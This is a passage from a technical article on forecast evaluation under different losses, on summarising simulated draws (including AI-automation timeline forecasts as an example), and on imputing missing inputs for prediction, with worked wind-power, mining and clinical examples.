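| Squared error | 55 |
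| Absolute error | 50 to 52 |
| Huber loss, changing over at 10 loaves | 52 |
| Absolute error as a percentage of the outcome | 50 |
| Shortage three times as costly as surplus | 57 to 66 |

The Huber loss, the subject of *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021), grows with the square of the error for small errors but only linearly for large ones. The forecast that minimizes it is a compromise between the mean and the median, and here it limits the influence of the 84.

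The choice between the mean and the median can also make very little difference. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) gives an example of a moderately skewed distribution with a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120. Reporting the median instead of the mean lowers the expected absolute error from 0.195 to 0.192 and raises the expected squared error from 0.060 to 0.062. If the predictive distribution is symmetric, as in the wind example, the mean and the median are equal.

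### Asking for a number without naming the loss

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly a comparison can go wrong when nobody has specified the loss. The example is a simulated asset value equal to the square of a normal variable with mean zero, so it is usually small and occasionally large. One forecaster knows the true variance each day and reports the true mean. Another always says 5, and another always says 0.05. These are their average scores over 100,000 days, with lower being better:

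| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Error ÷ outcome | Error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best possible for that column | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The forecaster who always says 0.05 knows nothing about the day in question but has a lower absolute error than the expert, who reports the mean. The outcome exceeds its mean on only about 32% of days, so the mean is usually too high. If the expert had known that forecasts would be scored by absolute error, they would have reported the median, which is 0.455 times the mean, and won easily with an error of 0.86.

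Percentage errors are even odder. When the outcome is close to zero, dividing by it makes a modest miss enormous, so the safest forecast is just above zero. Gneiting's forecast of 0.0000000001 misses by almost exactly 100% every day, yet it gets the best score in the column. Gneiting cites a 2007 survey by Fildes and Goodwin in which 44% of respondents used this error measure.

Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the loss in advance or asking for a named feature of the predictive distribution, such as its mean, and scoring the answers with a loss that suits that feature. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) repeats the advice but notes that it is rarely clear which feature to report. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) cites Kolassa, who extends the argument to training: it makes little sense to fit a model by squared error if it will be judged by absolute error. A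 forecaster who has draws can partly avoid these problems, because the same draws supply the mean for one user and a quantile for another.

Squared error is not the only loss that makes the mean optimal. Gneiting recounts how the statistician Leonard Savage found the others in 1971. Draw any convex curve $\phi$ (one that bends upwards) and its tangent at the forecast $x$. The loss is the height of the curve above the tangent at the outcome $y$:

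$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \left[\phi(x) + \phi'(x)(y-x)\right].$$ Choosing $\phi(x) = x^2$ gives squared error. For positive quantities, $\phi(x) = -\ln x$ gives

$$S(x,y) = \frac{y}{x} - \ln\frac{y}{x} - 1.$$

The loss is then 0.31 for forecasting 10 when the outcome is 20, and 0.19 for forecasting 20 when the outcome is 10. The mean is still the best forecast even though these losses are unequal. The bakery needs a quantile because its costs rise linearly on either side of the forecast.

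Some features of a distribution have no suitable loss. Gneiting gives a test for finding them, which a feature fails if two distributions share its value but a mixture of them does not. The variance fails because an outcome that is certainly 0 and one that is certainly 100 both have a variance of zero, while an even chance of either has a variance of 2,500. A forecaster can easily calculate a variance from draws, but no method of scoring that single number against outcomes will reliably reward the right answer. Conditional value-at-risk, which banks use to measure the average loss in their worst cases, has the same problem.

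### Two peaks and a long tail

In a rising gale, a wind turbine may run at full power or shut down for safety. Suppose its output is equally likely to be 100 or 0. Reporting the mean, 50, gives a squared error of 2,500 every time, even though the output will never be 50. Reporting either 100 or 0 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half, for an average of 5,000.

The median doesn't help here, because when the odds are even, every forecast from 0 to 100 has the same expected absolute error, 50. If the chance of a shutdown rises from 49% to 51%, the median falls from 100 to 0, while the mean falls only from 51 to 49. An engineer preparing for tomorrow should ask for the two outcomes and their probabilities, since a plan for half power will be wrong either way.

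The mean forecast of 50 is useful to a company with a hundred such turbines in places where the weather is independent. Its total output will average 5,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The mean of a total is the sum of the individual means whatever the distributions look like, which is generally not true of medians.

The scale on which the draws are averaged matters for skewed quantities. Suppose that the logarithm of a cost is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging draws of the cost gives $e^{1/2} = 1.65$ in the long run. Averaging draws of the logarithm gives 0, and transforming back gives $e^0 = 1$, which is the median cost. Reporting 1 makes the expected squared error about 9% larger than reporting 1.65 would, but reporting 1.65 makes the expected absolute error about 12% larger. For a single cost, either number could be reasonable. But someone who budgets 1 for each of a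 hundred independent costs will have 100 to cover a total that averages 165, with a standard deviation of about 22.

The two averages differ because the exponential function is curved. The premise about the target fails here because the forecaster averaged the logarithm of the cost, but the user wanted the cost itself. This is an easy mistake because many forecasting models use logarithms to keep their predictions positive. The safe procedure is to exponentiate each draw and then average. If the logarithms are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the formula $e^{m + s^2/2}$ gives the same result without simulation.

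Other curved functions cause the same trouble. The power carried by the wind is proportional to the cube of its speed. In the wind example, the cube of the mean speed is $11.6^3 = 1{,}561$, while the mean of the cubed speed is

$$11.6^3 + 3 \times 11.6 \times 9.76 = 1{,}901.$$

A forecaster who calculates power from the average speed will underestimate average power by 18%. Quantiles don't have this problem if the function only rises or only falls. For example, the median of the cubed speed is the cube of the median speed.

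### When the mean does not exist

Software will average any finite set of draws, so getting an average does not show that the distribution has a mean. For example, the ratio of two independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1 has no mean, because the denominator is close enough to zero often enough to produce very large ratios. The average of a million draws varies as much from one simulation to the next as a single draw does. The median is 0, and a few hundred draws estimate it well.

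An infinite variance is a less serious problem, because squared error still favours the mean as long as the mean exists. Every forecast then has an infinite expected squared error, so the formula at the start of the section cannot rank them. But the difference in squared error between reporting $a$ and reporting $\mu$ still averages $(\mu - a)^2$.

Averaging dates often causes trouble because some events may never happen. Suppose ten simulated runs put an event in 2030, 2032, 2034, 2037, 2041, 2047, 2055 and 2084, and in the other two it never happens. The mean date is undefined. Entering 2100 for the two missing dates gives 2056, and entering 2200 gives 2076, so the answer depends on an arbitrary choice. Leaving them out gives 2045, which is the mean date *if the event happens*. This conditional mean can get earlier even as the event becomes less likely. If new evidence changed the 2084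 run to "never", it would fall to 2039.

The median avoids this problem because "never" can be ranked after every date. With ten runs it lies between 2041 and 2047, and changing the 2084 run to "never" does not move it. If more than half of the runs never reach the event, there is no median date either. The probability that the event happens by a given year can be calculated in every case. For the ten runs above, it is 50% by 2045.

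Runs of this kind occur in a published simulation of AI progress. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, models when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks in the economy. The accompanying website, described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, summarises results for 10,000 random sets of parameter values. Its results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives an 89% probability of full automation before 2100. The other 11% of runs might reach it in 2101 or never.

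The page lists a median year of 2043.3, a 90th percentile of "≥ 2100" and a mean of 2051.5, with no explanation of what date the mean uses for runs at 2100 or later. Interpolating between the listed percentiles gives a mean of about 2053 if those runs count as 2100, and about 2047 if they are left out. The listed mean therefore probably counts them as 2100, in which case the true mean, if it exists, is later.

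Davidson also reports how long it takes to go from 20% automation to 100%, with a median of 2.9 years, and labels these figures as conditional on full automation by 2100. The condition makes the durations well defined, but it probably also shortens them. In the model, the transition tends to be slower when the necessary AI is harder to develop, and those runs are also the most likely not to reach full automation by 2100.

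Sometimes the event does not happen in any run. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model in which automation of AI research follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. A date for full automation would be meaningless, so the note gives the median year of 99% automation. Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when AI will outperform the best human programmers. It reports medians with open-ended intervals, which can be calculated without knowing how late the latest runs are. One forecast is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2025 to ">2050".

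When several summaries of a forecast are in circulation, readers mix them up. An updated model from Lifland and Jurkovic's project had 2027 as its most likely year and February 2029 as its median. AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers compared its old most likely year with a new model's output at median parameter values, which made its views seem to have changed more than they had.

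Running a model once at the median value of every parameter does not generally give the median of the simulations either. Suppose each of a project's two stages independently takes 1 year with probability 2/3 and 10 years with probability 1/3. The median of each stage is 1 year, so running the model at the medians gives a total of 2 years. But the total is 2 years only 44% of the time and 11 years another 44%, so the median total is 11 years.

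A 2026 update by the AI Futures Project also reports probabilities by date. With one forecaster's parameters, the model gives a 70% chance of reaching a milestone in automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The forecaster thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. A reader can use these numbers without assuming anything about the 20% of cases in which the milestone has not been reached by 2035.

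### Averaging whole paths

A draw can be a whole future path instead of a single value. Suppose a storm will certainly arrive next week, on Tuesday or Thursday with equal probability:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early storm (km/h) | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Late storm (km/h) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Average path (km/h) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

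The average path is the best forecast of each day's wind under squared error. Reporting it gives a total squared error of 200 over the week, whichever storm arrives. Reporting the early storm gives 0 or 800, an average of 400. But a builder who needs to know whether the wind will exceed 25 km/h would conclude from the average path that it won't, even though it will in either storm.

The peak has to come from each path separately. Both paths peak at 30, so the average peak is 30, while the peak of the average path is only 20. An average path can never have the higher peak, because the highest point of any path is at least as high as that path's value on any chosen day. In symbols,

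$$E\left[\max_t Y_t\right] \;\ge\; \max_t E\left[Y_t\right].$$

The same goes for the time at which a path first crosses a threshold. Here the paths first cross 25 km/h on Tuesday or Thursday, but the average path never does. Averaging the crossing days gives Wednesday, which is calm in both cases. Calculating within each draw is therefore necessary, but the mean of the results may still be a poor summary.

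Real forecasts have many more possible paths, and their ups and downs happen at different times, so averaging smooths them away. Under the wind rule from the earlier examples, a reading of 15 km/h today gives an average path of 14, 13.2, 12.6, falling towards 10. Each actual path also has daily random noise with a standard deviation of 2 km/h. Over two days, the higher of the two speeds averages 14.5, while the average path peaks at 14. The gap grows as the forecast covers more days.

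These calculations require paths drawn as a whole, with each day's draw used to generate the next. If the forecaster draws each day separately from its own predictive distribution, the average path is unchanged, but the days no longer rise and fall together. The standard deviation of the total for the next two days would then be only 3.2 km/h, when it should be 4.1 km/h.

### Estimated maps and simulated maps

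Mining geologists face the same choice when they map ore. Kriging estimates the grade of ore at an undrilled point by combining nearby samples, with weights that minimise the expected squared error. Geostatistical simulation draws many complete maps. Each map matches the samples at the drill holes and varies between the holes about as much as real ore does. Geostatisticians often call these maps equally probable, in the same sense that Wen and colleagues call their imputations equally likely.

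Suppose ore grades along a line behave like the wind speeds, with 50 metres taking the place of one day. Grades average 10 grams per tonne with a variance of 11.1, and points 50 metres apart have a correlation of 0.8. Two drill holes 100 metres apart show grades of 15 and 14. The kriging estimate for the point halfway between them is

$$10 + 0.488 \times (15 - 10) + 0.488 \times (14 - 10) = 14.4,$$

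which uses the same weights that filled in Friday's wind from Thursday's and Saturday's. Each simulated map has 14.4 plus random noise of variance 2.44 at that point. The average of 100 maps will typically be within about 0.2 of the kriging estimate, and more maps will bring it closer.

As the number of simulations grows, their average approaches the kriging estimate if the grades are jointly normal and both methods use the same mean and correlations. In other cases, the average approaches the conditional mean, which may not be a weighted combination of the samples. Gold grades are often strongly skewed, so geologists may krige their logarithms. If the logarithms are normal, exponentiating the estimate gives the median grade, which on average underestimates how much gold is in the ground.

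A kriged map is smoother than the ore. At points halfway between holes, the true grades have a variance of 11.1, but the estimates have only 8.7. If ore is worth digging above 14 grams per tonne, about 11.5% of those points qualify, but only 8.7% do on the kriged map. The right share comes from the individual simulations, as with the count of windy days. Groundwater engineers have a similar reason to keep the maps separate. A pollutant can travel quickly through a thin, continuous channel of gravel. If the channel is in a different place in every simulation, averaging the maps erases it, and the predicted arrival of the pollutant is much too late.

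Deciding whether to dig at one particular point is different. If profit is proportional to the grade minus a fixed break-even grade, expected profit depends only on the mean, so a company that must decide without drilling further should dig wherever the kriging estimate is above the break-even grade.

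## Forecasts when some of the inputs are missing

In the example with the failed wind sensor, tomorrow's speed was a linear function of today's, so entering the average for the missing reading left the forecast's mean correct, though it made the forecast too narrow. Most forecasting models are at least partly nonlinear, and in those models entering the average can shift the point forecast too.

### The bias from a single best guess

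Averaging wind speeds before cubing them understates power, as an earlier example showed, and so does filling in a missing speed with its average. Suppose a turbine's sensor has failed and the forecaster knows only that the speed is normally distributed with a mean of 8 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2. Leaving out the physical constants, the plug-in forecast of power is $8^3 = 512$. The mean over all the possible speeds is

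$$8^3 + 3 \times 8 \times 2^2 = 608,$$

so the plug-in forecast is 16% too low. A speed of 10 gives 1,000 and a speed of 6 gives 216, and the gain from the stronger wind is larger than the loss from the weaker one.

For a smooth rule $g$ and an input with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the correction is roughly half the curvature times the variance:

$$E[g(X)] \approx g(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(\mu)\,\sigma^2.$$

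The difference between the true mean and the plug-in forecast is zero for a straight line, positive where the curve bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. A real turbine's power curve bends both ways because output stops rising at a rated speed. If the rated speed is 12 and the missing speed has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, the plug-in forecast is full power, 1,728. The true mean is only 1,449, because half of the possible speeds are below the rated speed and the rest give no more than full power.

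The bias is hard to notice in a single forecast. With a mean speed of 8, the power has a standard deviation of 430, so a forecast that is 96 too low has an expected squared error only 5% higher. But the bias adds up over time. If the sensor is out for a hundred hours with independent winds, total power should be around 60,800, give or take 4,300, but the plug-in total is only 51,200.

Averaging over draws of the speed removes the bias but adds random error. The sampling error is 96 with 20 draws, as large as the bias removed, and 43 with 100 draws. Unlike the bias, this error cancels over many hours.

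Josse, Prost and colleagues (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, prove that averaging gives the best possible point forecast under squared error if two conditions hold. Let $f$ be the best predictor for rows with nothing missing, $x_o$ the observed inputs and $m$ the pattern of gaps. Then

$$E[Y \mid x_o, m] = E[f(X) \mid x_o, m] = E[f(X) \mid x_o].$$

The first equality requires the outcome's noise to be independent of the inputs and of which inputs are missing. The second requires the inputs to be missing at random. The last expression averages $f$ over draws of the missing inputs.

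Ice on a turbine could make the first equality fail by both stopping the sensor and slowing the blades. Output would then be lower in hours with a missing reading than in other hours with the same wind. In an extreme example from Josse and colleagues, $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome averages $X$ when $X$ is observed and $3X$ when it is missing. When $X$ is missing, a model fitted to the complete rows and averaged over draws predicts 1/2, but the correct prediction is 3/2. The remedy is to give the model an extra input, called a missingness indicator, that records whether the reading is missing.

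### Averaging predictions or averaging coefficients

The training table usually has gaps as well. A forecaster can fill them in $L$ times, fit a model to each completed table, and average either the models' predictions or, following Rubin's rules, their coefficients.

For a linear model with one input, let $\beta_i$ be the slope from the $i$-th completed table and $x_i$ the value imputed for the new row. Leaving out the intercept, the average prediction is

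$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\beta_i x_i = \bar\beta\,\bar x + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(\beta_i - \bar\beta)(x_i - \bar x).$$

The pooled forecast is $\bar\beta\,\bar x$, the average slope times the average input. If the new row is complete, every $x_i$ is the same, so the pooled forecast equals the average of the separate predictions $\beta_i x_i$. If the input is missing, the two forecasts agree when the slopes and the imputed values are uncorrelated across imputations. For example, with slopes of 0.7 and 0.9 and imputed inputs of 10 and 14, the separate predictions are 7 and 12.6, which average 9.8, while the pooled forecast is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6.

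In a logistic regression the two can differ even for complete rows, and the curvature formula shows by how much. Near a probability $p$, averaging the probabilities instead of the log-odds changes the answer by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\,v,$$

where $v$ is the variance of the log-odds between imputations. At $p = 20\%$, close to where the effect is largest, log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5 shift the answer by 1.2 percentage points. At 50% the shift disappears. An error of 1.2 points adds about 0.00014 to the expected squared error, which hardly any test on real patients could detect.

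This may be why Mertens and colleagues found so little difference in accuracy when they compared the two methods on the records of heart patients and leukaemia patients. The 1,053 heart patients had received a device that resynchronises the heartbeat, and 153 of them died within two years. Half of their records had a gap, nearly always in the same heart measurement, because the measuring device had failed. The 694 leukaemia patients had received stem cell transplants, and 184 of them died within a year. About a third of the leukaemia records had gaps, mostly in three variables.

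Mertens and colleagues used logistic regression to predict death, with 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 imputations. They tested the predictions by cross-validation, splitting the patients into ten groups and predicting each group from a model fitted to the other nine. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. For the heart patients, the score was about 0.11 under either method. It improved slightly between 1 and 10 imputations but not beyond that.

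They also ran each analysis ten times with fresh imputations to see how much a patient's predicted risk varied with the random imputations. The table gives the results for heart patients with incomplete records and an average predicted risk between 20% and 80%. Each figure is the distance, in percentage points, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the predictions' deviations from each patient's own average.

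| Imputations | Averaging predictions | Averaging coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 6.5 |

Predicting from a single imputation could easily give the same patient a 30% risk in one run and 45% in the next. Mertens and colleagues want clinicians to stop using single imputation for predictions. They suggest that around 1,000 imputations may be needed, whereas most clinical studies have used 5 to 10.

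They also conclude that the variation shrinks to zero only when the predictions are averaged. Their experiment does not isolate the effect of averaging predictions, because the two methods also used different cross-validation splits. When they averaged predictions, they made a new split of the patients for every imputation, so the variation from the splits averaged out along with the variation from the draws. When they averaged coefficients, they kept one split for all the imputations. After 1,000 imputations, the pooled coefficients should hardly depend on the draws, so most of the remaining 6.5 points probably come from the split. Patients with complete records still had 6.9 points of variation, which fits this explanation.

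A forecaster who fits the final model to all the data doesn't split it, so the results of both methods should stabilize as $L$ grows. The better argument for averaging predictions is that their average converges to the mean of the predictive distribution even when the model is nonlinear.

### Imputing inputs without the answer

Forecasters should use the outcome to impute missing training inputs, even though the outcome is what they aim to predict. Suppose the outcome equals a single input plus noise, so the true slope is 1. The input and the noise each have a variance of 1, and half of the inputs are missing completely at random. If the forecaster fills the gaps with random draws that ignore the outcome, the input and outcome are unrelated in the filled rows, and the fitted slope is 0.5. Drawing from the distribution of the input given the outcome restores the slope to 1.

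The outcome for a new row is not yet known, so the forecaster has to impute any missing inputs from the observed inputs alone. Tests on past data must also leave the outcome out of the imputation. If the imputer used a patient's death to fill in a missing heart measurement, the imputed value would contain information about the outcome being predicted, and the test would overstate the method's accuracy.

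Mertens and colleagues handle this with ordinary imputation software:

1. Delete the outcomes of one group of patients.
2. Impute everything that is missing in the whole table, including the deleted outcomes.
3. Throw away the imputed outcomes and fit the prediction model to the other groups.
4. Predict the deleted outcomes from the imputed inputs, then put the real ones back and move on to the next group.

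The values discarded in step 3 are stochastic forecasts of the outcome. Wen and colleagues keep these values in universal imputation, but Mertens and colleagues discard them because they want the final prediction to come from their logistic regression. They accept that a full Bayesian model of inputs and outcome together would probably predict best, but they avoid it because it is harder to build and validate.

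Step 2 reruns the imputation for every group, which is impractical when new rows arrive one at a time. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe *missForestPredict*, an R package that saves the random forests it used to fill the training table and can use them to complete a single new row without using that row's outcome. The package fills gaps with the forests' predictions rather than random draws, so a forecaster who wants draws needs different software, such as miceRanger, which also saves its models.

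### Rubin's variance formula

Each completed row gives a forecast with its own mean and variance. Rubin's formula combines them into a total variance:

$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{L}\right)B.$$

Here $W$ is the average of the $L$ variances and $B$ is the sample variance of the $L$ means.

The formula follows from the law of total variance. Let $Z$ be the missing values and $m(Z)$ the mean forecast once they are known. The outcome's distance from its overall mean $\mu$ has two parts:

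$$Y - \mu = \left(Y - m(Z)\right) + \left(m(Z) - \mu\right).$$

The part in the first bracket averages zero whatever $Z$ is, so it is uncorrelated with the part in the second, and their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = E\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid Z)\right] + \operatorname{Var}\left(E[Y \mid Z]\right).$$

$W$ estimates the first term on the right and $B$ the second. In the example with the failed wind sensor, the two terms are 4 and 5.76, for a total of 9.76. The extra $B/L$ accounts for the error in the point forecast, which differs slightly from $\mu$ because it averages only $L$ means.

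Suppose five completed rows give mean forecasts of 10, 12, 13, 15 and 20, each with a variance of 9. The point forecast is 14 and the variance between the means, $B$, is 14.5, so the total variance is $T$ = 9 + 1.2 × 14.5 = 26.4. A 95% interval based on the normal distribution runs from 3.9 to 24.1. With the variance of 9 alone, it would run from 8.1 to 19.9.

In a survey estimate, $W$ shrinks as data accumulate, but in a forecast it does not, because it is mostly the noise in the outcome. The formula also gives only a variance, so the forecaster still has to choose a shape for the distribution. A large set of draws of the outcome would show that shape directly.

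### A test on solar power

In *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data*, Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa (2026) apply the formula to solar panels in Čačak, Serbia. Their record has about 8,275 hourly readings from November 2022 to November 2023, with the last 1,650 hours reserved for testing. They forecast the next hour's output from the previous 24 hours of output and sunlight, 48 inputs in total. To imitate equipment failures, they removed whole weeks of output readings from both the training and the test data, 29.5% of the readings in all. They left the sunlight readings complete.

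They filled the gaps in two ways. Single imputation used the average output of past hours with similar sunlight. Multiple imputation used kNNSampler, which copies the output of one such hour at random, with $L = 5$ or $L = 10$. These are the shares of outcomes inside the 95% normal intervals with $L = 5$:

| Training data | Test inputs | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Lasso (a linear model) |
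|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Single | 74.4% | 83.8% | 83.0% | 85.1% |
| Single | Multiple | 84.1% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Multiple | Multiple | 85.2% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |

Using multiple instead of single imputation throughout hardly changed the accuracy of the point forecasts. The neural network's RMSE, as a share of the highest output, rose from 0.124 to 0.125, and the random forest's rose from 0.123 to 0.127.

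Most of the gain in coverage came from the test inputs, especially for the random forest. This makes sense because an error in one training row has little effect on a model fitted to thousands of rows, while an error in the latest reading directly affects the forecast.

Going from 5 to 10 imputations made little difference, and Pashmchi and colleagues conclude that 5 are enough. Five can be enough only because they assume the shape of the distribution and use the draws to estimate its mean and variance. Even so, a variance estimated from five values is very noisy, so some intervals will be far too wide and others too narrow, which coverage averaged over hundreds of hours does not show.

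They also tried intervals based on a gamma distribution, which cannot go below zero, just as output cannot. These intervals had lower coverage, at 78.3% for the neural network with five imputations throughout. Part of the reason may be that a gamma interval starts just above zero, so an hour with no output can count as a miss.

The coverage figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, $W$ comes from the models' errors on their training data, and these errors are too small if a model has partly memorised the data. This probably explains why the random forest stays at 85%. Errors on hours left out of the training would be a better basis for $W$. Second, $W$ is the same at noon and at midnight. If half of the scored hours were dark and the intervals always covered them, the neural network's overall coverage of 93.1% would mean only about 86% in daylight, when a grid operator needs the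 forecast, and its 83.0% under single imputation would mean 66%.

The comparison also changes both the number of imputations and the kind of value filled in, since single imputation uses averages and multiple imputation uses random draws. Averages make the training outcomes smoother than real ones, which lowers $W$. A run with a single random draw would have separated the two effects.

The scoring is puzzling too. Pashmchi and colleagues say they scored only hours in which the output reading had not been removed. After a week-long gap, only the next 24 scored hours have a missing input, so a different way of filling the test inputs can change the forecast only in those hours. With three one-week gaps in the test period, they would make up about 6% of the scored hours, too few to explain the 9.7-point rise in the random forest's coverage. Either the gaps took up more than three weeks of the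 test period, or the researchers also scored some removed hours, whose true values they had kept.

The result is in the direction the law of total variance predicts for all four models. Its size may be different at other sites. The study used one data set with artificial gaps, and a real power failure could also disable the sunlight sensor.

### Why a constant can be enough

A different line of research suggests that many forecasters could skip careful imputation. In the earlier turbine example, power averages 608 when the sensor fails. The forecaster could replace every missing wind speed with −1, in training and afterwards. The training rows marked −1 have an average output close to 608, so a decision tree that separates them from the rest forecasts about 608 for the next such row, without any draws or a model of the wind.

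Josse and colleagues prove that if one input has values missing at random, a forecaster can fill the gaps with any constant and train a sufficiently flexible model, and its predictions will approach the best possible ones as the data grow. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) extend this result in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* to almost all imputation rules and to values missing for any reason, including those missing not at random.

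The fill value works as a label for missingness, so it matters whether real readings can have the same value. Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, in *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data*, work out what happens if they can. At the fill value, the trained model predicts a blend of the average outcome for missing readings and the average outcome for real readings of that value. The weight on the missing readings is

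$$\alpha = \frac{\eta}{\eta + p},$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that the reading is missing and $p$ is the probability that it is observed and equals the fill value.

Suppose the sensor fails 10% of the time and the forecaster fills in the mean speed, 8. If speeds had unlimited decimal places, no real reading would be exactly 8, so $\alpha$ would be 1 and the forecast would be 608. But if the sensor rounds to one decimal place, about 1.8% of all rows have a real reading of 8.0. Then $\alpha$ is 0.85, and the forecast is 593 whether the 8 is real or filled in. Filling in −1 avoids the problem because no real speed is negative.

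When a missing value belongs to a categorical input, with categories such as "clear" and "cloudy", filling in the most common category mixes many missing values with real ones. More data will not fix this, but giving missing values their own category will. The best fill for this purpose is one that nobody could mistake for a real reading, which is the opposite of the usual advice about imputation.

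Values missing not at random can even make prediction easier. If a sensor cuts out during the strongest 10% of winds, a gap means that the wind is strong. For normally distributed speeds, the variance of the missing speed is then about a sixth of what it would be if gaps were unrelated to wind speed. Multiple imputation under the missing-at-random assumption would ignore this information and draw speeds that are too low, whereas a model trained on outcomes can learn it from the −1.

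### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern, which a linear model is not. In *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (2021), Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet show that when a linear model has one input, and that input is missing whenever its value is above a cut-off, the best value to fill in is the average of the values above the cut-off. Filling in the overall mean gives worse forecasts however much data there is. They propose fitting the fill value and the prediction model together. Le Morvan and colleagues likewise found that a neural network trained to fill in missing values and predict at the same time predicted better than several two-step methods on samples of realistic size.

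Flexible models can also predict poorly. When missing readings are filled in with 8, the ideal prediction is 608 at exactly 8 and 512 for readings just beside it, and a smooth model needs many rows to reproduce that spike. The problem is worse with several inputs, because the number of possible combinations of missing values grows quickly. Twenty-four hourly readings can be missing in $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, different combinations, and no training table contains them all.

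In practice, simple fills do surprisingly well. Bertsimas and colleagues filled gaps using either mean imputation or chained equations, then trained the best of five kinds of model. On artificial data with values missing completely at random, chained equations raised the share of variance explained ($R^2$) over mean imputation by 0.004 when the outcome was linear in the inputs and by 0.032 when it was not. When extreme values were missing, chained equations lowered $R^2$ by 0.10 and 0.13 respectively. On 36 real data sets with their natural gaps and outcomes, mean imputation was more accurate by an average of 0.004, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

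Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, measured how much predictions improve when missing values are imputed more accurately. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 data sets completely at random, which is the easiest case for an imputer, and combined four imputation methods with three prediction models. Raising the $R^2$ of the imputed values by 0.1 typically raised the $R^2$ of the predictions by 0.01 or less. The gain was about a quarter of that for XGBoost, a decision-tree method that was the strongest predictor in the study. With 50% of the values missing, switching from the worst imputer to the best would therefore raise XGBoost's $R^2$ by less than 0.01.

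Adding missingness indicators helped even though the gaps had nothing to do with the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suspect that an indicator lets a model predict differently for filled values without fitting a spike. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the indicators within each row, so that the indicators no longer showed which inputs were missing.

Work from 2026 mostly agrees. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) ranks methods by imputation error and by the accuracy of classifications made from the imputed data. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.16 in one set of experiments and 0.32 in another, and mean imputation often did better than methods with smaller imputation errors. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) reports more mixed results from a regression task. Filling the gaps with linear predictions could make XGBoost less accurate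 than leaving them empty, but filling them with random forests made it more accurate. The linear predictions also improved accuracy when combined with the paper's own method, which gives more weight to training rows that resemble the incomplete ones.

These studies evaluate point predictions and classifications, and their imputers mostly fill in a single value for each missing input. Le Morvan and Varoquaux say it is an open question how useful random draws and multiple imputation are for prediction.

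### When to average over draws anyway

Filling a missing input with a constant works only if the prediction model was trained on rows filled the same way. This excludes physical formulas, as well as models fitted to complete records or bought from a supplier. For example, entering −1 into the cube rule gives a power of −1, while averaging the rule's predictions over draws of the missing input gives 608. The theorem of Josse and colleagues on multiple imputation covers this averaging for such models.

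The same applies when a sensor fails for the first time. If a reading was never missing in training, the model has no outcomes from which to learn what −1 means, but a forecaster with a joint model of the inputs can still draw the reading from the others. Forecasts can also go wrong when the reasons for missingness change. Suppose a model has learned to treat −1 as a sign of a gale, because the old sensor cut out in strong winds. If the new sensor fails at random, the model will forecast a gale whenever it fails. Albu and colleagues found that a constant can be a strong signal. In some of their tests, tree models trained on mean-filled data did better than the same models trained on the original data with nothing missing. *missForestPredict* suggests, without proof, that this was probably because the constant revealed which values had been missing.

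The consistency theorems also concern only the mean. A tree trained by squared error may correctly forecast 608 for rows with a failed sensor, but the forecaster still needs an interval. A single error variance calculated from all the rows would be too small for rows with a missing input and too large for complete rows. Averaging over draws widens the forecast only where an input is missing, by an amount that depends on how well the other inputs determine the missing one.

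The drawback of repeated imputation is the computation and storage it can require. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that a forecaster with gaps in both the training data and the new row may have to store many models and run each on many completed versions of the row. A single fitted model requires much less, since a hundred draws need only a hundred predictions, and rows with nothing missing need one.

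## Direct estimation of the predictive distribution compared with imputation

A direct method calculates the predictive distribution, or chosen quantiles of it, from the inputs in one step. The forecaster does not have to choose a number of draws or worry about sampling error, although the fitted model can still be wrong. Most direct methods also need a value for every input, so forecasters have had to adapt them to handle missing values.

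### Predicting a shape

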